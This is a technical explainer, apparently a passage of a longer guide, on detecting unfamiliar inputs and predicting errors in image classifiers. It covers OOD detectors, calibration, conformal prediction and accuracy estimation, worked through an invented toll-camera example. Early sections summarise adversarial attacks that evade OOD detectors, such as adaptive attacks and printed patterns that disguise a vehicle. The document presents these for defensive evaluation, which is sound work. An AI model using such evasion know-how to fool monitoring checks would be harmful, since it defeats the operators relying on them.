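Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, ran 16 detectors for already trained networks on adversarial examples. The attacks targeted only the classifier, which makes this an easy test. One attack changes the image in a single step and another in many small steps. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and a fourth makes a visible change within a small square. These are some of the AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

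| Detector | Single step | Many steps | Smallest change | Visible square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.705 | 0.041 | 0.608 | 0.222 |
| Energy | 0.744 | 0.001 | 0.638 | 0.106 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.684 | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
| ViM | 0.713 | 0.052 | 0.599 | 0.245 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 0.9995 | 0.492 | 0.900 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.733 | 0.952 | 0.651 | 0.510 |

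BROAD found that attacked images looked more familiar than ordinary ones, and the energy score's 0.001 is a more extreme case of this. An engineer could also flag images that look too familiar. That would catch this attack, but probably not one that stops as soon as the answer changes, because the scores then stay close to normal.

Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate and gave partial credit only to the two based on Mahalanobis distance. Yet the ordinary Mahalanobis distance is close to guessing on two of the attacks, even though it detects the many-step attack almost perfectly, so a good result on one attack is weak evidence of how a detector will do on another. The researchers also observed that detectors tend to do well on natural shifts or on adversarial examples, but rarely on both. They do not think stopping attackers who adapt should be the ultimate goal for OOD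 detectors, which is reasonable if the operator has another way to recognise an attack.

Attackers can also start from an unfamiliar image. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) altered images that belonged to none of a network's classes so that the network assigned them to a class the attacker had chosen. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on such images rose from 0.53 to 1.00 after the alteration. Detectors that caught close to 85 percent of the unaltered images missed up to 99.8 percent of the altered ones. Against networks trained to resist adversarial examples, attacks succeeded up to four times as often when they started from unfamiliar images as when they started from familiar ones. Adding a small number of these altered unfamiliar images to the training data made the networks more robust, even against altered images from datasets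 not used in training.

At the toll lane, a tractor with a carefully designed pattern could therefore pass as a motorcycle without being flagged. The image would be both a new-class shift and an attack, and neither a low OOD score nor a confident answer would be a good reason to trust the result.

Newer work has not removed the weakness. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a way to train networks so that detection holds up better under attack, and reports that training on one kind of attack also helped against others.

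 It also calls the robustness of OOD detectors "insufficiently explored".

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, with a threshold that flagged 5 percent of familiar images. The detector caught every altered image when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attacker took it into account. The attack still succeeded at least 99 percent of the time. A second detector of the same type, fitted to different data, also caught none, so keeping the detector's exact settings secret would not have helped.

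*TriScore* (2026) presents a detector that combines the energy score with two other checks, including whether the network's answers stay consistent when the image is transformed. Attackers who ignored the detector got 16 to 77 percent of images misclassified without being detected, depending on the network. Attackers who took the detector into account succeeded with 86 to 99 percent. At least 99 percent of the same images also evaded five standard scores that the attack had not targeted. *TriScore* therefore does not claim to be robust against attackers who take the detector into account.

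### Evidence from outside the image

An attacker who controls every pixel of an image may have much less control over the circumstances in which it arrives. At the toll lane, these include other frames of the same vehicle, readings from the road sensors, the number plate and the record of earlier trips. The OWASP AI Exchange discusses the identity of the source and patterns across a series of inputs as evidence of this kind. The other cues below are inferred from how a toll lane works, and an operator would have to measure their reliability on site.

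Suppose a camera takes ten frames as a truck approaches, and the network classifies it as a truck in nine and a car in one. Somebody may have altered the frame classified as a car, but glare can also spoil a single frame. A road sensor that counts five axles under a supposed car is stronger evidence of an attack, because changing the picture does not change the axle count, but a car towing a caravan also has extra axles. Agreement between frames doesn't rule out an attack, because someone with access to the data link could alter all ten, and a printed pattern appears in every frame. Sehwag and colleagues note that attackers who work with physical objects have to allow for changes in brightness, scale and rotation, so a well-made pattern may fool the network from several angles.

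The source's identity and history can also help. If the system has read a vehicle as a heavy truck on 200 earlier trips and now reads it as a car, a clerk should look at the picture. OWASP recommends identifying users because this reduces the number of potential attackers and links actions to people. It also warns that insiders can misuse their access and that attackers can take over legitimate accounts. Number plates have the same weakness, since a driver can copy someone else's. A lack of history is especially misleading, because a newly released car has none.

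Many attackers have to search for an input that works, and the search leaves a trail of similar inputs. OWASP estimates that an attacker who knows nothing about a model needs thousands of queries to find an adversarial example, while one with full knowledge typically needs about a tenth as many. Visible patches take only tens of queries. OWASP suggests looking for dense groups of nearly identical inputs, often with rising confidence, and comparing inputs across a whole time window in case the attacker mixes in unrelated ones. At the toll lane, the trail might be one truck that returns night after night with a slightly different pattern. However, a commuter's car also produces nearly identical pictures every day, and engineers testing the camera produce systematic ones. An attacker can also make the trail harder to spot by spreading the attempts over several vehicles, or leave none at the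 toll lane by developing the pattern on a similar model.

Another cue is who would gain from the error. A haulier saves money if the network classifies a truck as a car, but a van driver has no reason to want the van classified as a truck. To use this cue, the operator needs other evidence of the vehicle's true class, such as the axle count. An error that lowers the toll may still be innocent, and in the invented toll camera example there are a hundred harmless novelties for every attack. Some attackers may want to disrupt the system or embarrass the operator rather than save on tolls.

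The best sign that a novelty is harmless may be that it appears on the vehicles of many unrelated drivers. A new car model soon turns up in several lanes with different owners, whereas a pattern designed to fool one toll system will probably appear on few vehicles at first. This doesn't help with the first car of a new model. It can also mislead later, because someone may sell a pattern that works, and vehicles registered to different companies may belong to one fleet. If every vehicle in one lane suddenly looks strange, the engineers should check the other lanes, because the cause could be a faulty or manipulated camera. On a snowy day, nearly every vehicle looks unfamiliar, so an attack may go unnoticed.

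### What the cues are worth at the toll camera

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack after a cue appears. It is easiest to apply to odds, the number of attacks divided by the number of harmless pictures:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × P(cue | attack) / P(cue | harmless)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. In the invented toll camera example, the detector raises 5,378 flags in a day, of which 3 are attacks, so the odds of an attack start at 3 to 5,375. Suppose a cue appears with 60 percent of the flagged attacks and 0.3 percent of the harmless flags. Its likelihood ratio is 200, so it is very strong evidence. The table shows the average daily numbers, including those for a second cue with the same rates.

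| Evidence | Harmless pictures | Attacks | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | 5,375 | 3 | 0.06% |
| Flag and one cue | 16.1 | 1.8 | 10% |
| Flag and two independent cues | 0.05 | 1.1 | 96% |

Among flagged drivers with one strong cue, there are still nine innocent drivers for every attacker. Two cues together are nearly conclusive, but an operator who requires both will find only about one of the day's five attacks, because the system did not flag two of them and some of the others lack one of the cues.

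The 96 percent figure assumes that the cues are independent, meaning that the first does not make the second more likely, either among harmless pictures or among attacks. But real cues often share a cause. A dirty lens can cause disagreement between frames and between the network and the road sensor. A car with a caravan has an unexpected axle count, and the network's answer also seems to lower the toll, so two cues appear even though nobody is cheating. If the second cue appears in one in five of the harmless pictures that show the first, while its rate among attacks stays at 60 percent, then 3.2 harmless pictures and 1.1 attacks remain, and the probability of an attack is about 25 percent instead of 96.

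Likelihood ratios are also hard to measure. The operator can count how often a cue appears in ordinary traffic, but three flagged attacks a day are too few to show how often it appears with attacks, and nobody may ever confirm most of them. Staged attacks can provide an estimate, though real attackers may behave differently. If they learn to avoid the cue, so that it appears with only 6 percent of attacks, the ratio falls to 20 and the probability of an attack after one cue falls to about 1 percent.

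The probability that a flag is an attack also depends on conditions at the lane. On the day of the first snow, with about 30,000 flags and still only 3 flagged attacks, a cue with a ratio of 200 would raise that probability to about 2 percent. It might be lower, because snow can also cause frames and sensors to disagree.

Unlike the OOD score, these cues can reveal an attack that looks familiar, so the operator should check them on unflagged pictures too. Attacks are rarer in this group, with 2 for every 94,620 harmless pictures. If the cues have the same rates here, one cue raises the probability of an attack to about 0.4 percent, and two independent cues raise it to about 46 percent.

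### When intent stays undecided

For many pictures, an attack will remain a real possibility but far from certain. OWASP advises matching the response to the strength of the evidence and the possible harm. When confidence in an attack is high, the system can stop processing. When confidence is low or the impact is negligible, logging may be enough. In between, OWASP suggests operating more conservatively, for example with temporary human oversight, and monitoring the source more closely. It warns that overly aggressive responses disrupt legitimate use.

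The toll operator can often charge the right amount without deciding whether the driver was cheating. A clerk can recognize both the truck with the printed pattern and the new car for what they are, and will still see a truck in a picture that somebody altered imperceptibly. The operator can then bill the vehicle correctly and leave any accusation of fraud until there is more evidence, which matters when nine out of ten suspects are innocent. However, if every doubtful picture goes to a clerk, an attacker could try to overload the clerks.

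While it is unclear whether a picture is an attack, the operator should keep it along with related evidence such as the other frames, the sensor readings and the model version. The operator should leave the picture out of the training data for now, in case someone planted it to influence later versions of the model.

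## Judging whether the model will be right about a single image

Once an attack seems unlikely, the operator needs to know how probable it is that the model's answer is right. The model can be right only if the image belongs to one of its classes, so this probability is the product of two factors:

P(correct) = P(known class) × P(right | known class)

Suppose an unfamiliar vehicle enters the toll lane. In this invented example, there is a 90 percent chance that it belongs to one of the five toll classes, and if it does, there is an 85 percent chance that the model picks the right one. The probability of a correct answer is then:

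0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765

The model will be wrong about 23.5 percent of such vehicles. Ten percent belong to new classes, so none of the model's labels is right for them. The model mislabels 15 percent of the rest, which adds another 13.5 percent (0.90 × 0.15). Even a perfect detector of new classes would catch only the first group.

### Estimating the two factors

The operator can estimate both factors from pictures that people have checked. Suppose clerks check the 400 pictures with the highest OOD scores from recent months, leaving out suspected attacks. If 360 of them show a vehicle from a toll class, the first factor is 360/400 = 0.90. If the model was right about 306 of those 360, the second is 306/360 = 0.85. A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the model is right about a new picture with an OOD score in the same range is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. With 400 pictures, the sampling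 error is about 4 percentage points either way. The estimate assumes that the next unfamiliar vehicles will be about as hard to classify as the earlier ones.

Using the model's accuracy on ordinary traffic as the second factor would make the product too high, because the model is less accurate on unfamiliar vans than on common ones. If its accuracy on ordinary traffic were 99 percent, for example, the product would be 0.891.

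The softmax output can refine the second factor for each picture, but it does not estimate the first, because "none of these" is not one of the options. Even if an output of 85 percent for "van" were perfectly accurate, it would be the probability that the vehicle is a van assuming that it has a toll class.

A less specific answer may be right when the specific one is wrong. Suppose the outputs for a new vehicle are 45 percent for van, 40 percent for car and 15 percent for the other three classes together. "Van" is then about as likely to be wrong as right, but "car or van" has 85 percent, which is enough if both pay the same toll at that hour. A less specific answer can also raise the first factor. The farm tractor has no toll class, but it is a vehicle. If the factors for "vehicle" were 0.99 and 0.98, that answer would have a 0.97 probability of being correct. It doesn't determine a toll,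 but it is good enough for counting traffic.

### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety check should look for the model's errors directly instead of looking for unfamiliar images. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the true answer for the image x. A perfect check would accept every image in the model's scope and reject every other image. The scope is specific to one model, so a second network trained on the same images has a different scope and needs a different check. The set of familiar images, by contrast, depends only on the task and the training data.

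An OOD detector rejects unfamiliar images even when the model reads them correctly, which makes the system less available. It also lets through the model's errors on familiar images. The first problem can't occur under new-class shift, but the second can occur alongside any kind of shift.

To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues used three collections of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and photographs of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets, of which three had new classes, three had changed brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and three had adversarial examples. They tested each of the 27 pairings with two networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet.

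They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy in an experiment because the researcher knows which images are unfamiliar. Across the 18 combinations with new classes, it missed a median of more than 7 percent of the model's errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed a larger share under appearance shift and attack, where it also rejected a large share of correct answers.

These percentages depend on the mixture of images, and the toll camera's is much less favourable. Suppose the model misreads 1 percent of the 99,495 ordinary pictures and, as before, one in five of the 500 novelties. It then makes 995 errors on ordinary pictures and 100 on novelties. A perfect OOD detector would catch about 9 percent of these errors but also reject 400 correct answers.

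The second experiment compared six real monitors: the softmax baseline, the energy score, each of these two combined with ReAct (which clips unusually large features), the Mahalanobis distance, and Outside-the-Box. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them. Across the 54 combinations of image set and network, the results depended on whether the monitors had to find unfamiliar images or errors. For example, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching unfamiliar images. The researchers gave the other five monitors the best possible thresholds, which an operator could not do in service.

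They also found a simple way to improve Outside-the-Box, which is to fit it without the training images that the network misclassifies. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out made the boxes tighter and raised average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision stayed at 0.68.

### Where familiar ends

Under appearance shift, it is also unclear which images a detector should count as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34:

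| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

Accuracy falls at every step, with no obvious boundary. A detector that rejects everything from factor 2 upwards discards about four correct answers for every error it prevents at factor 2. One that rejects only from factor 4 upwards lets through all the errors at factors 2 and 3, and still discards correct answers at factor 4. Individual images also don't follow the average. The network recognised one cat even at factor 4, but misclassified a frog in the original photograph.

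When a toll camera faces a low sun, whether the model classifies the vehicle correctly is a well-defined question that a clerk can settle afterwards, but there is no useful answer to whether the bright picture is "really" unfamiliar.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view with more models. They tested nine detectors on 45 ImageNet classifiers and eight test sets, four with new classes and four with known ones. They counted an error whenever a detector kept a wrong answer or rejected a right one. No detector consistently beat the softmax baseline by a significant margin. On one network, the baseline's error rate was 36.5 percentage points lower than ViM's, while on another, ViM was the best detector but led by only 0.14 points. They set the thresholds on images that the networks had trained on,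 which may have favoured some scores over others, so the exact gaps are less reliable than the finding that no detector consistently beat the baseline.

### Two rules for rejecting an image

The best rule for rejecting errors differs from the best rule for rejecting unfamiliar images. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, set out both. For errors, let a wrong answer cost 1 and a rejection cost c, a number between 0 and 1. If the system accepts the most probable class, its expected cost is 1 minus the probability of that class. It should therefore accept the image when:

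maxᵢ P(y = i | x) ≥ 1 − c

Under Chow's rule with c = 0.1, the system should act on its answer only if the top class has a probability of at least 90 percent. The true probabilities are unknown, so in practice systems use the softmax output instead.

For unfamiliar images, let π be the share of all images that are familiar. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the system should accept an image when familiarity is the more probable explanation, which means:

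p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) > (1 − π) / π

The first rule compares the known classes with one another, while the second compares them as a group with everything else, regardless of which known class fits best.

The rules can conflict. For example, suppose a single feature describes every vehicle. Vans and trucks are equally common, and their feature values have means of −2 and 2 respectively, each with a variance of 1. Vehicles without a toll class make up 0.5 percent of traffic, and their values are spread evenly from −10 to 10. With c = 0.1, the first rule requires a class probability of at least 0.9, and the second requires a density ratio above about 0.005.

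| Feature | Top class probability | Density ratio | Error rule | OOD rule | P(correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.1 | Reject | Accept | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 4.0 | Accept | Accept | 0.998 |
| 8 | Almost 1 | 0.00000006 | Accept | Reject | 0.00001 |

The vehicle at 0 is halfway between a van and a truck. It probably has a toll class, but nobody can tell which. The vehicle at 8 is far from both classes, but it is so much farther from the vans that "truck" gets a probability near 1. P(correct), in the last column, is the top class probability multiplied by the probability of a known class, which is calculated from the density ratio and π. Only the vehicle at 2 passes both rules, and it is the only one whose answer the system should trust.

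The reject regions can overlap. If vans and trucks were much farther apart, a vehicle halfway between them would be both ambiguous and unlike anything in the training data, and both rules would reject it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues use this overlap to explain why the softmax baseline is a reasonable detector of new classes as well as errors, but the baseline fails in the outer region.

Their experiments show what the difference costs. These are AUROCs for a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100, first for separating new classes from familiar images (averaged over six test sets) and then for separating the network's errors from its correct answers on familiar images:

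| Method | New classes | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.742 | 0.849 |
| Energy | 0.764 | 0.768 |
| ODIN | 0.766 | 0.690 |
| LogitNorm | 0.825 | 0.796 |
| Flat-minima training | 0.729 | 0.874 |

ODIN adjusts the image and the softmax function to separate new classes better, and LogitNorm changes the training for the same purpose. Both methods and the energy score are better than the baseline at detecting new classes but worse at predicting errors. Uncertainty about the label is useful for predicting errors, although Li, Lu and colleagues criticised output-based OOD scores for measuring it.

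Zhu, Zhang and colleagues propose flat-minima training, which steers the network towards weights that can change slightly without affecting its answers much. This tends to widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. The same network reached 0.802 on new classes when they replaced the softmax score with energy, so one network can detect both errors and new classes if each task has its own score. An operator who bought a finished model can't retrain it, but can ask the supplier how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show this. In the last phase of one training run, accuracy kept rising while the AUROC for errors fell.

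Confidence also predicts errors less reliably when conditions change. The baseline's AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.901 to 0.799 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.849 to 0.774 on CIFAR-100 when images were corrupted, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Flat-minima training raised the figures for corrupted images to 0.852 and 0.806. A low softmax output on a snowy day therefore still suggests an error, but less reliably than in good weather.

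### Using two scores at once

A system that may decline to answer performs selective classification. Its coverage is the share of inputs on which it acts on the model's answer, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the system acts on all 400 of the checked toll pictures, coverage is 100 percent and the risk is 23.5 percent. If the model was at least 90 percent confident on 250 of the pictures and right about 225 of those, acting only on those 250 would lower coverage to 62.5 percent and the risk to 10 percent.

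Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, extend this to two scores. The system accepts an answer only if the image looks familiar enough by an OOD score and the softmax confidence is also high enough. Their evaluation mixes familiar images with new classes, and counts every accepted image of a new class as an error. One of their measures, DS-F1, combines two quantities:

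precision = correct accepted answers / all accepted images

recall = correct accepted answers / all familiar images

DS-F1 is the highest value of 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) that any pair of thresholds achieves. The other measure, DS-AURC, is the lowest risk that any pair achieves at each level of coverage, averaged over all levels, so lower is better. Coverage here counts only familiar images.

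For an ImageNet classifier, adding the Mahalanobis distance as a second score alongside the softmax score helped more over the whole range of thresholds (measured by DS-AURC, where lower is better) than at the single best setting (measured by DS-F1). DS-AURC fell from 0.241 to 0.226, or about 6 percent, when the new classes resembled the familiar ones ("near"), and from 0.098 to 0.077, or about 21 percent, when they did not ("far"). DS-F1 stayed at 0.706 on near images and rose only from 0.791 to 0.793 on far ones.

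Part of this advantage follows from the definitions, because if the best pair of thresholds is chosen in hindsight, either one can be switched off, so two scores can never do worse than one. Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they chose the thresholds with one set of new classes (CIFAR-10) and applied them to another (handwritten digits). Two scores reached an F1 of 0.260, compared with 0.249 for the better single score. The best thresholds in hindsight would have given 0.319. The second score still helped, but it raised F1 by less than choosing thresholds on the wrong kind of new class lowered it.

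They also present SURE+, a training recipe that combines several existing techniques, and report that it gave the best results across most OOD scores. On ImageNet it had the highest accuracy, 88.5 percent compared with 86.9 for standard training. But with the Mahalanobis distance on near images, its DS-AURC was 0.155, worse than the 0.140 from a simpler recipe that mixes training pictures with other patterns.

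Two strict thresholds would suit the toll camera poorly. The test counts only new classes as unfamiliar, but many of the unfamiliar vehicles the camera photographs are new varieties of known classes. A system that rejects every picture with a high OOD score would reject the newly released car even when the model classifies it confidently and correctly.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of the pictures it labels with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent should be labeled correctly. Good calibration would let the operator read the second factor directly from the softmax output.

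Temperature scaling is a common way to correct an overconfident model. It divides the raw scores by a constant T before the softmax step, and engineers choose T using labelled images that the network did not train on. For example, with raw scores of 5, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the top class's probability is 96 percent without scaling and 72 percent with T = 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's answers don't change.

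Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence separates errors from correct answers. A model that is right 94 percent of the time and reports 94 percent confidence for every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for the pictures it misread as for the rest. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling barely changed the AUROC for detecting errors. Label smoothing, a training method that improves calibration, reduced that AUROC from 0.901 to 0.814 on CIFAR-10.

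The correction also assumes that incoming images resemble the ones used to choose T. In a hypothetical case where engineers chose T using summer pictures, predictions made with 90 percent confidence may be right 90 percent of the time in July but only 70 percent of the time in the first snow. The model's accuracy on farm tractors is zero at every level of confidence.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested how well calibrated models remain under realistic changes, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. In two tasks, the test images came from other subpopulations of the same classes, as when a new car model appears in the class "car". Models that started from a large pretrained model were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch,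 on both familiar and shifted images.

For a single model, adding a small number of unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration set was the most effective step. This often made calibration on familiar images worse, so a toll operator would get less accurate confidence scores on ordinary days in exchange for more accurate ones on unusual days. Methods designed for changed conditions were not necessarily better than simpler ones. The study's results are averages over groups of images, so they can help an operator choose a sensible default method, but they can't show that the confidence score for one new vehicle is accurate.

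### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. If four of them classify an unfamiliar vehicle as a van and one classifies it as a truck, the disagreement suggests the answer is uncertain. Roschewitz and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of several networks improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, and worked best when engineers calibrated each network before combining them. They also cite earlier work in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members.

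Disagreement reveals errors only when the networks make different mistakes. Suppose each of five networks misreads an unfamiliar van 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong together in 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent, of cases. But the networks usually learn from the same pictures, so a new input is likely to expose a gap that they share. If none of the pictures shows a van with a high roof, all five may rely on height and call such a van a truck. In the extreme case, they are all wrong together 20 percent of the time.

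Even on familiar images, an ensemble can be only slightly better than a single network at finding errors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues collected CIFAR-10 results from earlier studies, in which an ensemble had an AUROC of about 0.92, compared with 0.91 for a single network's softmax output. Disagreement is a good reason to hand a picture to a clerk, but agreement among similar networks is little assurance that they are right about a new vehicle.

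### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of classes and promises that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. In the common "split" version, engineers set aside labelled pictures that the network did not train on and proceed as follows:

1. For each picture, they compute a score such as 1 minus the softmax output of the correct class. A high score means that the correct class looked improbable.
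2. They sort the scores and choose a threshold that about 90 percent of them do not exceed. With 1,000 pictures, this is the 901st smallest score.
3. For a new picture, the system includes every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every class with an output of at least 30 percent. If the model outputs 48 percent for van and 41 percent for car on a new vehicle, the set is {van, car}. The toll system could charge automatically when the set contains one class and hand over the case otherwise.

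The promise does not depend on how good the network is, though a poor network produces larger sets. But it requires exchangeability, which *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains as the condition that the new image and its label follow the same distribution as the calibration images. An unfamiliar vehicle violates this condition. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the promised rate held on familiar test images but not when the images changed. The promise can also fail when the mix of classes changes, as might happen at the toll lane on a holiday when there are few trucks.

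Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all traffic. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a method can meet a 90 percent target by covering familiar samples while systematically failing on unseen ones. At the toll lane, novelties make up 0.5 percent of traffic. If the sets contained the right class for 90.5 percent of ordinary pictures and for no novelties, the overall rate would still be 90 percent. The rate can also be lower than average among sets with a single class, which are the ones the system would act on.

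Corrections exist for some kinds of shift. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) describes one that recalibrates on unlabelled images from the new conditions, using the model's own answers as labels. This reduced the loss in reliability but made the sets larger. The method requires a collection of the new images and a limit on how much the appearance of each class has changed, so it could help after a week of snow but not with the first car of a new model. It also can't help with the farm tractor, because if the model is confident that the tractor is a truck, the set will be {heavy truck}, the same as for an ordinary truck.

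### Why the OOD score is still useful

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, and their evidence supports this. An operator still has reason to keep the OOD score, because calibration and conformal prediction depend on new images resembling the calibration images, and the score is one of the few warnings that they may not. The softmax output is also least reliable far from the training data. This fits Li, Sha and colleagues' finding that a second score helps most with novelties that differ strongly from the familiar classes. Even Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images when testing how well a monitor finds errors.

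The most practical approach is to use the OOD score and the model's confidence together to estimate the probability that the model is right. Among the 400 toll pictures with the highest OOD scores, the model was right on 225 of the 250 where its confidence was at least 90 percent, an accuracy of 90 percent, and on 81 of the other 150, an accuracy of 54 percent. Both figures count vehicles without a toll class as errors. Suppose the same high confidence goes with 99.5 percent accuracy on pictures with ordinary OOD scores. A confident answer is then 20 times as likely to be wrong when the picture has one of the highest OOD scores, and the softmax output alone would not show this difference.

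Whether 90 percent is enough to charge a driver depends on the costs of a wrong bill and a clerk's time. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the pictures used to produce it. If the model extracts features from a tractor that are much like those of a common truck, the tractor's OOD score will be ordinary and the model's confidence high, so the system will give it the same 99.5 percent estimate as a real truck.

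## Estimating accuracy on a whole group of new inputs

An unfamiliar input that recurs is easier to judge than one that appears once. Suppose 60 cars of the newly released model pass through the toll lane each day (again an invented figure). The operator can estimate or measure the vision system's accuracy on this group. The operator can also see from one car that the group belongs to a toll class, so the first factor in the probability of a correct answer becomes 1 for the whole group. For farm tractors, which belong to no toll class, that factor becomes 0 and the operator needs no further estimate.

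Separating the groups also keeps an average from hiding a failure. The model was right about 306 of the 400 checked toll pictures with the highest OOD scores, or 76.5 percent. Suppose 40 of these pictures show a new type of delivery van with a high roof, and the model was right about only 4 of them. Its accuracy is 10 percent on these vans and about 84 percent on the other 360 pictures.

The operator should define the group by something other than the network's own output, such as the camera's serial number or the car's make and model, which the operator can look up in the vehicle register by number plate. If the group contained only pictures that the OOD detector had flagged, the accuracy estimate would not apply to unflagged pictures of the same car model.

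### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a way to estimate accuracy on a group without labelling any of its pictures. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), needs labelled familiar pictures that the network did not train on. An engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Count the model's errors on the labelled familiar pictures.
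2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the number of familiar pictures below it equals the number of errors.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled new pictures. The share below the threshold is the estimated error rate.

For example, suppose the model misreads 40 of 1,000 familiar pictures, and exactly 40 of the 1,000 have a confidence below 0.62. If 45 of 300 pictures of the new car fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 15 percent and the estimated accuracy is 85 percent.

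ATC estimates how many answers are wrong without identifying which ones. Of the 40 familiar pictures below the threshold, perhaps 25 are errors and 15 are correct, while another 15 errors lie above it. The total is still right because the correct answers below the threshold offset the errors above it. The estimate for the new car is right only if these two groups are also equal in size for its pictures. If the model confidently classifies the new car as a van, the estimated accuracy will be far too high.

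Garg and colleagues measured how far the estimates were from the true accuracy. One version applied temperature scaling and then used entropy, a measure of how widely the softmax output spreads over the classes. Its estimates were off by an average of less than 5 percentage points on most of their image collections, and by 0.8 points on new photographs that researchers had collected for ImageNet's classes.

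The new car resembles a harder case. BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks, groups ImageNet's classes into broader ones, so that a network can learn a broad class from some varieties and face others in the test. These are the average gaps in percentage points, for test sets that include other changes such as image corruptions:

| Benchmark | Varieties seen in training | New varieties |
|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
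| ENTITY-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| LIVING-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| NONLIVING-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

ATC still did better than the older methods. On the new varieties in NONLIVING-26, averaging the model's confidence gave a gap of about 30 points. But the toll operator cannot judge whether automatic billing is safe from an estimate of 85 percent that may easily be 10 points off.

### Agreement between models

A second method builds on a regularity that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found across many models and kinds of shift. Models that were more accurate on familiar images were usually also more accurate on shifted ones, and the relation was often close to a straight line:

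Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, which makes the line fit better. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals.

An engineer who knew a and b could predict a model's accuracy on the new pictures, but measuring a and b directly requires labels for those pictures. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) counted how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, right or wrong, which requires no labels. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same line, so agreement can be used to estimate a and b.

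The engineer therefore measures agreement on familiar and new pictures for many pairs of networks, fits a and b, and applies them to the familiar accuracy of the network in service. In this invented example, the numbers in brackets are the values of Φ⁻¹:

| | Familiar pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of networks 1 and 2 | 93.3% (1.5) | 84.1% (1.0) |
| Agreement of networks 1 and 3 | 84.1% (1.0) | 69.1% (0.5) |
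| Accuracy of network 1 | 97.7% (2.0) | Estimate: 93.3% (1.5) |

Both agreements drop by 0.5 on the stretched scale, so a = 1 and b = −0.5. Applying the same drop to network 1's accuracy gives the estimate.

A refined version, which also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new pictures, was off by an average of 1.3 percentage points both on images with artificial snow and on satellite images from other times and regions. It did worse on Camelyon17 (5.5 points) and on iWildCam (5.0 points), a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at new locations, but ATC was off by about 12 points on both.

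Unlike ATC, this method can show an engineer, without labels, that its estimates are doubtful. It would have done so on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where the agreements fitted a line poorly.

A toll operator with a single purchased network has no pairs to compare, but could ask the supplier for versions saved during training. Baek and colleagues also tested saved versions from one training run and got average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two collections. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that, for networks built on a large pretrained model, the method depends on making the networks differ in the right way, especially by giving their last layers different random starting values.

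### How the estimates held up in later tests

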